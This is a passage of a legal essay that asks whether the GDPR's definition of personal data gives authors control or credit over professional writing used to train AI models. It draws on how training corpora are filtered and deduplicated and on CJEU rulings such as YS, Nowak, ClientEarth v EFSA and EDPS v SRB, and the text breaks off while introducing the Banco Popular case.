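# Whether the GDPR's definition of personal data protects professional ideas used in AI training

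## What the GDPR protects and what an AI training corpus contains

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the handling of information about people. It was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to see it and, in some circumstances, to have it erased, and it places duties on the companies and public bodies that use it. The regulation does not cover information that falls outside its definition of personal data, however important that information may be to the person who produced it.

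Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text, much of it written by professionals and academics. Some of these contributors want control over their ideas, credit for them, or payment. They might turn to the GDPR because it covers the whole EU and gives rights to individuals, whereas copyright often belongs to a publisher or an employer. But the GDPR is meant to protect people with regard to information about them, and an idea about flood models or contract law is not obviously information about anyone.

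An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A hydrologist posts a 600-word comment, under her own name, on a public forum for engineers. In it she proposes a new way to calibrate a flood model, that is, to adjust the model's settings until the floods it simulates match the floods on record. Some months later an AI developer established in the EU assembles a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns. Her contribution may enter the corpus in one of these forms:

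- (a) the comment with her name on it;
- (b) the comment word for word, without her name;
- (c) her method, restated by someone else in other words.

### The definition of personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR applies the term "personal data" to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whom it calls the data subject. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", in particular from an identifier, such as a name, an ID number, location data or an online identifier, or from factors specific to their "physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity".

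Lawyers usually divide the definition into four elements, and information has to satisfy all of them. The widest is "any information", which does not have to be private, sensitive or even true. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* begins its list of examples with a name and surname, a home address and an email address, which are rarely secret. The hydrologist's comment therefore does not fall outside the law just because it was published.

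"Relating to" requires a link between the information and the person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, looks for that link in the content, purpose or effect of the information. The link is hardest to establish for professional ideas. It is easier to say that a signed comment relates to its author than to say the same of a calibration method, because any competent engineer could use the method.

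Recital 26, one of the numbered paragraphs in the GDPR's preamble that help courts interpret its articles, explains how to decide whether a person is "identified or identifiable" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The test considers every means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else, such as singling one person out from a group. Cost, time and available technology all help determine which means are reasonably likely. Data without a name can therefore still be personal data, but a merely theoretical chance of finding the person is not enough to make it so.

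A "natural person" is a human being, not a company or a university. A position paper that an engineering institute issues in its own name is therefore not the institute's personal data, though the people it mentions may be data subjects. Under Recital 27, the GDPR does not cover dead people's data, but member states may make their own rules for it.

Article 2(1) also limits the GDPR to certain kinds of processing. The regulation covers personal data processed wholly or partly by automated means, and manually processed data only if it belongs in a filing system, such as a cabinet of indexed records. "Processing" includes almost anything done with data, from collection and storage to erasure. Because AI training corpora are built by automated means, this condition rarely affects whether the GDPR applies to them, which usually depends on whether they contain data that meets the definition of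 personal data.

Information that doesn't meet the definition of personal data is anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July 2026, treat information as anonymous if it does not relate to any human being, or if the human being it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. A table of river levels is normally anonymous because it relates to nobody. A medical record stripped of every identifying clue still relates to a patient, but it is anonymous because nobody can realistically identify that patient.

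Pseudonymised data does not meet this standard. Under Article 4(5), it is data that can be linked to a specific person only with further information, which the holder keeps separately and under safeguards. Suppose the forum replaced the hydrologist's name with "contributor 4471" and stored the list of names on another server. The forum could still look her up, so the comment would remain personal data for the forum. It is less certain that the comment would be personal data for a developer who received it without the list, because the EDPB accepts that the same information may be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

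The regulation also defines roles. The controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor acts on the controller's behalf, and a recipient is anyone to whom personal data is disclosed. In the invented case, the hydrologist is the data subject, at least while her name is on the comment. If the developer hires a firm to collect text according to its documented instructions, the developer will generally be the controller and the firm may be its processor. If the developer takes over a dataset that another company has already collected, each is in principle a controller for its own part of the work. This reading comes from the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another consultation draft of July 2026.

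### How developers build a corpus

Web scraping is the automated copying of material from websites. The EDPB divides it into four steps: the developer sets criteria for what to collect, copies the data into its own storage, cleans it, and then structures and stores the rest. The criteria may limit collection to pages in one language or on one topic, or they may be so loose that a crawler follows every link it finds. With criteria that loose, the developer may have little idea whose data it holds.

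Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered over many years. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much of such an archive is discarded. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. They trained on 3.15 billion of these, about one in eighty of the original number. The selection favoured pages that a classifier rated highly, and it gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the web. Such a procedure tends to keep text like a careful technical comment.

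Removing duplicates can also unintentionally separate a text from its author. When the Olmo 3 pipeline finds near-identical documents on different sites, it keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If another site reposts the hydrologist's comment without the byline and the crawler visits that site last, the pipeline keeps the unsigned copy, which is form (b), and removes the signed one. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, treats two documents as duplicates only if they share more than 90 per cent of their 20-grams (runs of twenty consecutive units of text). Under that rule, someone else's account of the method in new wording, form (c), would count as a new document.

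Developers then remove identifiers, though they differ a good deal in which ones they look for. Kandpal and colleagues search for text that matches the typical patterns of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and replace it with placeholders. A personal name has no such pattern, so this step would delete the hydrologist's email address and leave her name. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, describes detecting a wider range of identity markers and calls the outcome "robust anonymization". This is an engineer's use of the term, and whether the result is anonymous in the sense of Recital 26 is a separate legal question.

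The Olmo 3 developers filtered PDF documents by asking whether each type of document was meant for the public. A bank statement and a conference paper may both contain a name and an employer, but their rule removes the bank statement and keeps the paper, including the names in it. This step removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs. The rule is sensible for privacy, and it means that authors' names often remain in published professional work because the developers chose to leave them there.

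In the last step, training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in the corpus, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model does not store the corpus as a file, but it can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them.

A website can object to all this through robots.txt, a small file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Most developers who respect the file check it only when they crawl. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss project behind the open model of that name also applied it retroactively, using robots.txt files from January 2025 to filter crawls going back to 2013 and deleting whatever the files blocked. Where the project found no file, it treated the text as usable. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same retroactive policy for the model's successor. Even this unusually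 strict practice follows the wishes of whoever runs the website, and the hydrologist, who posted on someone else's forum, has no robots.txt file of her own.

### Professional material in the corpus

Academic PDFs, about 84 million documents, supplied 13.6 per cent of the text in the final Olmo 3 mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 per cent. The Common Pile contains openly licensed research papers and the abstract of every paper on the preprint server arXiv, whatever licence the author chose for the full text. It also includes questions and answers from StackExchange, a group of forums where specialists help one another, and programmers' comments on each other's proposed changes on GitHub. Patents are its second-largest source, and it also has government reports and court opinions.

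Kandpal and colleagues value scholarly text because it exposes a model to technical terms and formal reasoning. They compared a model trained on their corpus with one trained on the same amount of text from FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web pages. The model trained on their corpus scored higher on two benchmarks of scientific and scholarly knowledge, but lower on most others. They cautiously suggest that the share of relevant text explains the result. If they are right, professional writing contributes something to a model that general web text does not easily replace, which helps explain why the people who wrote it think they are owed something.

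Brokers are asking companies to sell internal documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets to AI developers, and the pitches that the magazine WIRED reviewed mention one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Firms that wind up failed start-ups also sell the start-ups' code and message archives. The largest known sale involves Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier. The archive included 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

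In November 2026 a US bankruptcy judge let Google buy Spirit Airlines' data for $10 million. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to have the rest de-identified under an independent assessor, and not to try to re-identify anyone. The flight attendants' union accepted these terms, which protect employees' identities but do not address credit or payment for the know-how in the messages.

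Contributors often cannot find out whether a corpus contains their work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum it must contain. The research group AIAL looked for these summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. The hydrologist could search the Common Pile or the Apertus data, which anyone may download, but for most commercial models she would have to guess.

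### Information, text and idea

Someone in her position may want to protect several things, which the law treats separately. Data protection law, in the EU chiefly the GDPR, covers information about her, such as the fact that she wrote the comment and holds the views in it. Copyright law covers her 600-word text by giving the author certain exclusive rights to copy, distribute and adapt it. No single body of law covers the idea and the credit for it. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so protection for these comes in part from patents, contracts, confidentiality law and academic custom.

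An author's interests in privacy and recognition can conflict. Removing her name from a text helps protect her personal data, and the GDPR does not apply to data that are fully anonymous. But removing her name also harms her if she wants credit for her ideas, and a developer could not easily restore that credit later. Kandpal and colleagues point out that crediting authors is fairly simple when passing on their texts, but tracing a model's output back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem.

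If the comment enters the corpus with the hydrologist's name, the name identifies her. It is unclear whether her reasoning and the method itself are also personal data, and whether that status would let her stop the training or only find out about it. If the comment enters without her name, anyone can still find her by pasting a sentence of it into a search engine, as long as the original is online. That leaves open whether the nameless copy is still personal data, and for whom. The restated method contains neither her name nor her words, so it may no longer relate to her, even though it may be the only part of the comment she cared about.

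## Exam answers and legal analyses: when intellectual work relates to its author

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, has twice decided whether someone's written reasoning was personal data. One case concerned an immigration official's legal analysis, the other a trainee accountant's exam answers. Both arose under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018. The GDPR's definition of personal data is essentially the same, so lawyers still rely on both judgments.

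### The official's analysis in YS and Others

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014, known as YS and Others), three foreign nationals wanted to know the reasons for Dutch officials' decisions on their residence permit applications. The official handling such an application writes an internal document called a minute. It normally gives the official's name and telephone number, the applicant's details and statements, and the applicable legal provisions. It also contains a "legal analysis", in which the official applies those provisions to the applicant's case. The analysis may take a few sentences or several pages, and a thorough one discusses whether the applicant's account is credible.

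The ministry provided minutes on request until July 2009. It stopped because the requests took too much time, applicants often misunderstood the analyses, and officials had begun to record less of their internal discussion. After that, it sent applicants only a summary of the personal data in the minute. One of the three applicants, M, had received a permit without stated reasons, and the analysis might have shown why officials had not recognised M as a refugee. The applicants argued that the directive's right of access covered the whole document.

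The Court found that an applicant's name, date of birth, nationality, religion and similar details in the minute were plainly personal data. The legal analysis might contain such data but was not itself personal data. The Court reasoned that the analysis was, at most, information about how the authority had assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation.

The Court also relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check that data about them is correct and lawfully processed. An applicant can have a wrong date of birth corrected, but cannot use data protection law to correct an official's reading of asylum law. Giving applicants the analysis would therefore have created a right to see administrative documents, which the directive did not provide. A full and intelligible summary of their data was enough to satisfy the right of access.

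The European Commission and three governments had argued that an analysis of one person's situation does relate to that person. The Court disagreed, and Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who gave the judges non-binding advice before they ruled, took an even narrower view of personal data. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) recounts that Sharpston thought only facts about an individual could be personal data. The Court did not adopt that distinction.

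Nobody asked the Court whether the analysis was data about the official who wrote it. Officials came up only in the minister's argument for secrecy, which was that they would write less freely if applicants could read the minutes. The Court saw no need to rule on that argument because it had already decided that the analysis was not personal data. Its final answer, that the analysis "cannot in itself be so classified", is broad enough to seem to apply to the official as well, but its reasoning concerns only the applicant. YS therefore does not establish that professional analysis never relates to the professional.

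### The exam script in Nowak

Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam in strategic finance and management accounting for the fourth time in the autumn of 2009. He challenged the result without success, then asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said was not personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner took the same view of exam scripts in general and declined to investigate. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court allowed his appeal and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

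Nowak was easy to identify because the institute could match the number on his script to him. It did not matter that the examiner who marked it might not know whose it was. It was harder to decide whether the answers *related* to him. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to that person by reason of its "content, purpose or effect". The test closely follows a 2007 opinion in which the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, regarded any one of these links as sufficient.

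The Court found that the exam answers related to Nowak through their content, purpose and effect. Their content showed how much he knew and, in some cases, his "intellect, thought processes, and judgment". A handwritten script also contained a sample of his handwriting. The institute collected the answers to evaluate his fitness for the profession, and the result could affect his chances of entering it or of getting a particular job. The Court considered it irrelevant that candidates could bring reference material into the exam.

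Advocate General Juliane Kokott's Opinion explains more fully why a candidate's answers about accounting are information about the candidate. Kokott (2017), in *Peter Nowak contre Data Protection Commissioner*, conceded that the answers alone were probably not personal data, since exam questions are usually abstract or deal with invented cases. But an exam script links the answers to the candidate and records how that person performed. Answers in the candidate's own words strengthen the link because they show how he thinks and works, though she would have reached the same conclusion about a multiple-choice paper. She contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which collects information that does not depend on who supplied it, and the Court adopted this contrast.

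This contrast is awkward for someone whose work has entered a training corpus. A developer who copies the hydrologist's comment about flood models, even with her name on it, is not trying to find out how good a hydrologist she is. The developer is more like the organiser of a survey than an examiner, so the link by purpose is weak. The link by effect is also doubtful. The Working Party considered it enough that someone might be treated differently from other people as a result of the processing, but training a model on her comment would not ordinarily cause anyone to treat her differently.

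The remaining link is content. Her comment shows her knowledge and judgment at least as clearly as an exam answer would. If one link is sufficient, a signed comment should qualify as personal data through its content alone, and this is probably the better reading. But all the links were present in Nowak's case, so the Court did not have to decide whether content would be enough for a technical text that nobody had collected to assess its author.

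### The examiner's comments

The Court of Justice then held that an examiner's notes on a script relate to the candidate, because they record an assessment of his performance and may decide whether he passes. It added that they also relate to the examiner. The same information can be personal data about several people, provided that each is identified or identifiable.

The examiner resembles the hydrologist more than the candidate does, because the examiner and the hydrologist each give a professional judgement on something other than themselves, and neither is being tested. The Court said very little about why the comments relate to the examiner, beyond describing them as the examiner's opinion or assessment. No examiner was a party to the case, and the outcome did not depend on the point. Kokott reasoned that, because the comments relate to the examiner, the examiner's rights could in principle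 justify limiting the candidate's access to them. The Court returned to the status of opinions in 2025, in a case about comments passed on under codes instead of names.

### What the candidate could not do

The Court of Justice said the exam questions were not "as such" the candidate's personal data, so the rights of access and rectification did not extend to them. Peers (2017), in *Privacy and data protection in universities*, takes this to mean that candidates cannot use data protection law to see the questions in advance. A well-made question also reflects its author's knowledge and judgment, but, as with the Dutch analysis, nobody asked whether the questions were data about their author.

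Ireland had worried that a candidate who could rectify his personal data would demand to correct his wrong answers. The Court replied that accuracy depends on why the data were collected. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, including his mistakes, and a wrong answer is therefore accurate data about the person who gave it. He could ask for a correction if the institute had confused his script with another candidate's, if part of it was missing, or if a comment did not record what the examiner thought. Kokott added that a candidate who considers a comment unfair should appeal against the mark.

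The same reasoning would limit an author's ability to have an old opinion corrected. If the hydrologist later found a flaw in her method, the comment would still be an accurate record of what she had proposed. She would have a better case for rectification if a dataset put her name to someone else's comment.

The Court was more generous about what happens to a script after the exam. It accepted that a candidate has a legitimate interest in objecting if the institute wants to publish his answers or send them to third parties without his permission. He might also have the right to have them destroyed once nobody can challenge the result, because the institute would then no longer need to keep them in a form that identifies him. These are the closest things in the judgment to an author's control over a text. But the Court based the candidate's interest on the protection of his private life,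 and an exam script is confidential, so someone who has published her work under her own name cannot make quite the same argument.

All these rights are subject to restrictions that protect other people's rights and freedoms. The Court mentioned the restrictions without applying them to the facts, and Peers found that part of the judgment very vague.

### Whether the two rulings fit together

If the Court had applied the test from Nowak to the Dutch legal analysis, the analysis would very likely have passed. Officials wrote it to help decide the case of one named applicant, whose right to stay in the country could depend on it. The title of Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice’s Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* shows that at least some lawyers understood YS as narrowing the definition of personal data. Purtova concludes that Nowak effectively reversed YS. Dalla Corte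 (2019), in *Scoping personal data*, instead reads both judgments as implicitly accepting the Working Party's approach.

The judges in Nowak cited YS as a contrast and did not say that they were overruling it. They reasoned that it made sense to let a candidate check whether exam answers and comments were accurate and whether the institute still needed them, whereas an applicant could not check a legal analysis in this way. Kokott acknowledged that the reasoning in YS seemed at first sight to fit an examiner's comments, but she distinguished them partly because they make little sense without the script, which is itself personal data.

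Neither distinction is very convincing. A clerk could attach one applicant's legal analysis to another's file, or lose a page of it, which is the kind of error the Court thought a candidate should be able to correct. And an analysis of someone's asylum claim makes little sense without the facts of the claim, which are personal data too.

The judgments also differ on whether the rights of access and rectification can help determine what counts as personal data. In YS the Court used them for this purpose, but in Nowak it held that the classification could not depend on whether those rights would follow. The later approach is sounder because the definition also determines whether a controller must keep the information secure and whether a regulator can supervise its use. A court that narrows the definition to avoid an inconvenient access request removes those safeguards too.

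The two results are compatible if YS is confined to legal analyses in administrative files, a reading Purtova also considers possible. The conflict matters less to authors than to the people they write about, because it concerns whether an assessment relates to the person assessed. Only Nowak addresses whether it also relates to the person who made it.

### The "law of everything"

Purtova's larger concern is that a definition this wide has almost no limit. Her example is weather data from Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven where sensors record noise and visitors' movements, and a weather station measures rainfall, temperature and wind. The city, the police and several companies run the project, partly to predict and calm disorder, for instance by changing the street lighting. Although rainfall is not about anyone, the partners are likely to use the data to influence how visitors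 behave, which links the data to those visitors by purpose, and they could identify visitors from video footage or Wi-Fi tracking. Purtova argues that rainfall on Stratumseind is therefore personal data. She expects nearly all information to become personal data as sensors spread and software draws conclusions that nobody can predict.

She welcomes the broad reading for the near future and does not want a narrower definition. In her view, information that can affect people should carry some protection. But she is troubled that the GDPR attaches the same demanding duties to every kind of personal data. If those duties applied to almost everything, she argues, organisations could not meaningfully comply. They would buy certificates and trust marks instead, and regulators would have to choose which breaches to pursue. In the long run, she would abandon the distinction between personal and non-personal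 data and look for protections that can be scaled to the situation.

Dalla Corte replies that the definition is elastic, and that courts can read it narrowly enough to keep it workable. In his example, an insurer uses average rainfall to set the price of car insurance. On a broad reading, the rainfall figure would be personal data about every customer in the area, because the insurer uses it to decide what each customer pays. He calls this argument extreme, "if not plainly absurd", but admits that existing authorities can support it. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) also argues that the concept is broad but not limitless.

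Lundström and Slokenberga still find the law uncertain, but they suggest in *Evolution of Personal Data in the Court of Justice's Case Law* that rulings from 2024 and 2025 arguably allow somewhat clearer boundaries. Dalla Corte is right that judges are not obliged to follow the definition to every conclusion it implies. They refused to do so in YS, but that case is not encouraging for his argument, since the Court abandoned part of its reasoning three years later.

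Even if the definition of personal data covered everything, authors would gain less than they might expect. Purpose and effect link information to the people on whom someone uses it, who are seldom the people who thought of it. Suppose an insurer uses the hydrologist's method to set premiums for houses on a flood plain. The resulting figures would relate to the householders, because they determine what the householders pay. They would not relate to the hydrologist, who would have no more say over the method than before.

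### Access to a record, not ownership of its content

Neither the judgment in Nowak nor Advocate General Kokott's Opinion mentions copyright or any other intellectual property right. The closest passage is Kokott's remark that exam bodies severely punish candidates who pass off other people's work as their own. She uses this to show that an exam measures one person's performance, and she does not suggest that a candidate owns his answers. Recital 63 of the GDPR mentions intellectual property, but as something that a person's right of access should not harm.

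She would treat even a multiple-choice paper as the candidate's personal data, although he has only ticked boxes. The protection depends on what the record reveals about him, not on whether he has created anything original. It is also not exclusive in the way that ownership is, since the same comment can be personal data about both the examiner and the candidate.

The right of access also has limits. In a second complaint, Nowak claimed that the institute had destroyed the originals of his data. According to BDK Advokati's *Nowak*, the Irish Court of Appeal relied on YS in July 2020 to hold that the directive gave him a right to his data but not to the original documents. Article 15(3) of the GDPR requires the controller to provide "a copy of the personal data", which may entitle people to more than a summary, but it is still a copy of information about themselves.

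If Nowak had worked out a better way to value a company in one of his failed exams, he could ask to see the script, object if the institute tried to publish it, and perhaps have it destroyed once the result was final. But an examiner who remembered the method could teach it to others, and nothing in the judgment would entitle Nowak to credit or a fee.

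## Scientific experts' comments released without names

Two years before Nowak, the Court of Justice decided *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), a case about scientists who had commented on a technical document. Their position was closer to the hydrologist's because nobody was testing them. The case established that information from someone's professional activity can be personal data, and can remain so after publication.

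### The guidance and the missing names

Under a 2009 EU regulation, a company seeking approval for a pesticide must submit peer-reviewed studies of its side effects on health and the environment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, set up a working group to write guidance on this requirement. The group sent its draft to two EFSA bodies, a panel on pesticides and a steering committee, whose members included scientists from outside the agency. These external experts commented on the draft, and the working group revised it in response.

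Two campaign groups, Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) and the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, believed that the guidance would let industry disregard independent research. *EU institutions must reveal names of experts*, from the campaigning website GMWatch, explains why they cared who had written the comments. Geoff Frampton, a scientist hired by EFSA, had recommended a complete review of the literature. According to GMWatch, unnamed panel members replaced this with the Klimisch criterion, a way of grading studies devised by employees of the chemical company BASF. It gives its top grade only to studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for conducting and recording laboratory work that generally only industry studies observe. This is one side's account, but if it is right, a few experts' comments changed which evidence regulators would take seriously.

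The groups asked for the comments in November 2010. EFSA refused, saying it needed to protect its decision-making, and published the final guidance in February 2011. The groups sued in April. That December, while the case was pending, EFSA withdrew its refusal and sent them the comments with the experts' names deleted. It cited data protection, which it had not mentioned before.

According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2013), EFSA's website by then listed the experts, with their biographies and declarations of interests. The groups also had all the comments, and the only thing they still didn't know was which expert had made each one.

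### Authorship as personal data

The groups argued that this link was not personal data. The General Court rejected that argument, as did the Court of Justice on appeal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, intervened against the groups in the appeal.

EU institutions and agencies had their own data protection law at the time, Regulation 45/2001, whose definition of personal data had the same core as the GDPR's. The groups wanted to know which expert had written each comment. The Court reasoned, in paragraphs 27 to 34 of its judgment, that information connecting a particular comment to a particular expert concerns an identified person and is therefore "a set of personal data".

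The groups had objected that the experts were giving scientific opinions in a professional capacity, on a committee that served the public. The Court replied that information does not stop being personal data because someone provides it as part of a professional activity. It cited, among other cases, a judgment about the minutes of a meeting between the European Commission and a business organisation. The list of participants in those minutes was personal data, even though they were all there for work.

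The Court also found it irrelevant that the names and comments were already public. It relied on its 2008 judgment in Satamedia, about a text-message service that supplied details of Finnish people's incomes already printed in a newspaper. The General Court had used another example. Everyone can find out who the members of the European Parliament are, but a list of those who belong to a particular pension scheme is still personal data. In the same way, separate public lists of experts and comments do not reveal who wrote which comment.

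The groups also said that the comments did not concern the experts' private lives. The Court considered this irrelevant because "personal data" and "data relating to private life" are different concepts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects them in separate articles, and the EDPS (2015) had argued at the hearing that the article on personal data also covers professional data.

Finally, the groups pointed out that there was no evidence EFSA had tried to find out whether the experts objected to disclosure. The Court held that information can be personal data whether or not the person objects to its disclosure.

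Nowak left open whether a technical text can relate to its author through its content alone, and these findings help answer that question. EFSA had asked for the comments to improve a document, not to assess the people who wrote them. The EDPS told the Court that the content of the comments was enough to make the combined information personal data. The Court did not discuss content, purpose and effect separately, but it reached the same result without asking why EFSA had collected the comments or how they might affect the experts. That strengthens the case for treating a signed forum comment in the same way.

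This deserves only limited weight, because the Court's reasoning is only a few sentences long and the campaigners did want to use the information to judge the experts. The Court also classified the connection between comment and expert as personal data, without saying that a scientific argument about how to grade studies is by itself information about the scientist who made it.

### Why the Court still ordered disclosure

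The groups lost on the definition but won the case. Article 8(b) of Regulation 45/2001 allowed an EU body to give personal data to outsiders who showed that they needed it, unless there was reason to think that disclosure might harm the legitimate interests of the people concerned. In that case, the body had to weigh the competing interests.

The groups first relied on the general principle that public authorities should be open. This failed because transparency does not automatically take priority over data protection. They did better with the more specific argument that critics often accused EFSA of using experts with ties to industry, and that a study by PAN Europe had found that 8 of the 13 members of one EFSA working group had links to industry lobbies.

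The General Court had found this insufficient, saying that the groups already knew the experts' names and interests and had not challenged any expert's independence. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the groups could hardly challenge an expert's impartiality without first knowing what that expert had written. EFSA had paid these experts to help prepare guidance that would affect businesses, so the public needed to see how each expert's own scientific opinion might have influenced it.

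The groups did not have to prove that anyone was biased. Pecsteen (2015), in *Public access to documents*, reads the judgment alongside one from the same month on the European Parliament's pension scheme, and concludes that an apparent conflict of interest can be enough. She considers scientific advisers as much a part of EU decision-making as officials. The EDPS disagreed with that comparison, saying that scientific experts are not public figures in the way politicians are and that a request for data about them might need fuller justification.

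According to the EDPS's *Data Protection and privacy case-law*, a set of staff notes on recent judgments, Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón argued that people who ask for names should have less to prove when the data concern professional activities. The Court did not adopt such a general rule and relied on the particular accusations against EFSA.

EFSA also claimed that disclosure could harm the experts, and gave examples of personal attacks on people who had advised it. The examples came from documents that the campaigners had submitted to show links with industry, and the Court found that they did not prove that naming the expert who made a comment would endanger anyone's privacy or integrity. It said disclosure might even help the experts, by removing the suspicion about such links or giving them a chance to contest it. The Court added that if an unsupported claim like EFSA's were enough,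 EU authorities could keep their advisers' contributions anonymous in every sector. It annulled EFSA's decision.

### What EFSA disclosed afterwards

On 28 October 2015 EFSA sent PAN Europe the draft documents with tracked changes and the names of the panel and working group members who had suggested them. It did not name its own staff, and it identified member state representatives only by country. NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* reports that PAN Europe was "happy for now" but had asked its lawyers whether to challenge the remaining deletions.

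EFSA said that the judgment covered only external experts. It argued that its staff were already subject to rules on independence and to internal and external checks. The national representatives had commented on behalf of their governments, so nobody could treat the comments as their personal positions.

This is a reasonable account of what the judgment required EFSA to release, but it doesn't take the comments outside the definition of personal data. A record that a named official submitted a comment is information about what that official did at work, even if the opinion is the government's. EFSA's approach can also present an individual's contribution as an institution's, because the published record would credit only the country even if one scientist at a national agency wrote the whole comment.

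EFSA still worried about the effect on scientific debate. Its executive director, Bernhard Url, told NutraIngredients that scientists also need "a protected room" in which they can speak freely and challenge each other. This concern has some merit, since a junior scientist may hesitate to criticise a senior colleague by name. But it supports keeping discussions confidential, and EFSA had already released what the experts said.

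### Comments without credit

EFSA removed the experts' names and then released the scientific content of their comments in full. Nobody in the case argued that data protection entitled the experts to decide who could read their comments or use the ideas in them. The only recorded objection to releasing the comments themselves was EFSA's concern for its own decision-making, which it had since dropped. If one of the experts had proposed a better way to grade pesticide studies, ClientEarth could have used the proposal in its next report, but could not have credited the expert.

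An AI developer who deleted only the byline from the hydrologist's comment would be doing much the same as EFSA did. The reader or the model would receive her method without the information that she devised it. The campaigners' case did not settle whether comments without names are still personal data for the recipient. The Court took up that question ten years later in EDPS v SRB.

Data protection served here to conceal authorship. The hydrologist might hope that, if the link between her and her comment is personal data, the law will help her preserve it. But the same classification gave EFSA a reason to withhold the link, and EFSA did not need the experts' agreement to do so. The EDPS confirmed at the hearing that the law did not require EFSA to ask the experts if they objected. None of them was a party to the case, and the judgments do not record what any of them wanted.

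Some of the experts may have been glad that their names were withheld. In January 2016 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than 80 per cent of the national experts in the EU's assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate had refused to have their names made public. GMWatch (2016), which republished the article, adds that almost 95 per cent did not agree to have their interests published. These figures come from critics of the assessment and are not about the experts in the EFSA case, but they suggest that professionals do not always want credit, particularly when their work is controversial.

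The experts' names eventually came out because the public had an interest in checking EFSA's advice for bias. The Court did not suggest that the experts deserved recognition, and nobody had asked it to. Its reasoning would give little help to an author whose text is in a training corpus, where there is usually no public decision to scrutinise and no suspicion about the writers. Academic custom gives scholars a much more direct claim to credit than this judgment does.

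### The limits of the comparison

The case was about access to documents held by an EU agency. Regulation 2018/1725 has since replaced Regulation 45/2001, but this does not weaken the findings on personal data. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos (2026) points out in *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* that where the newer regulation follows the same principles as the GDPR, courts should interpret the two in the same way. The findings on disclosure are harder to transfer because they depend on a rule about when EU bodies may give personal data to outsiders, and that rule has become stricter. Applicants must now show that they need the data "for a specific purpose in the public interest".

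Rantos was advising on a dispute in which members of the public had asked for the names of the people who negotiated the EU's COVID-19 vaccine purchases, and for their declarations that they had no conflicts of interest. The Commission identified 22 declarations. Because they were identical except for the name, signature and date, it released a single copy without those details. Deleting them removed nearly everything the applicants wanted to know, whereas the EFSA experts' comments kept their scientific content.

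The Commission argued that the EFSA case was different, partly because the applicants there already knew who the experts were and had alleged that those experts had links to industry. Rantos advised the Court to reject the Commission's appeal against the lower court's ruling in favour of disclosure. His Opinion is not binding, and Eunews (2026) reported in June that the judges were just beginning their deliberations.

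Neither the old rule nor the new one applies to a private AI developer, which also has no general duty to open its documents to the public. Campaigners could not use the EFSA judgment to find out whose comments a developer had put in its training corpus, nor could the hydrologist use it to make the developer put her name back.

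## Opinions passed on under codes instead of names

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice considered whether comments were still personal data when held by an outside firm that had received them with a code in place of each author's name. The comments came from people who had invested in a failed Spanish bank.

### The Banco Popular comments

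On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution, a procedure that replaces ordinary insolvency. The SRB wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments, and Banco Santander took the bank over. The affected shareholders and creditors might be owed compensation if they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. The SRB asked the auditing and consulting firm Deloitte to assess whether they would have. In August 2018 the SRB published a version of Deloitte's valuation with a preliminary decision on compensation, then invited the affected shareholders and creditors to respond.

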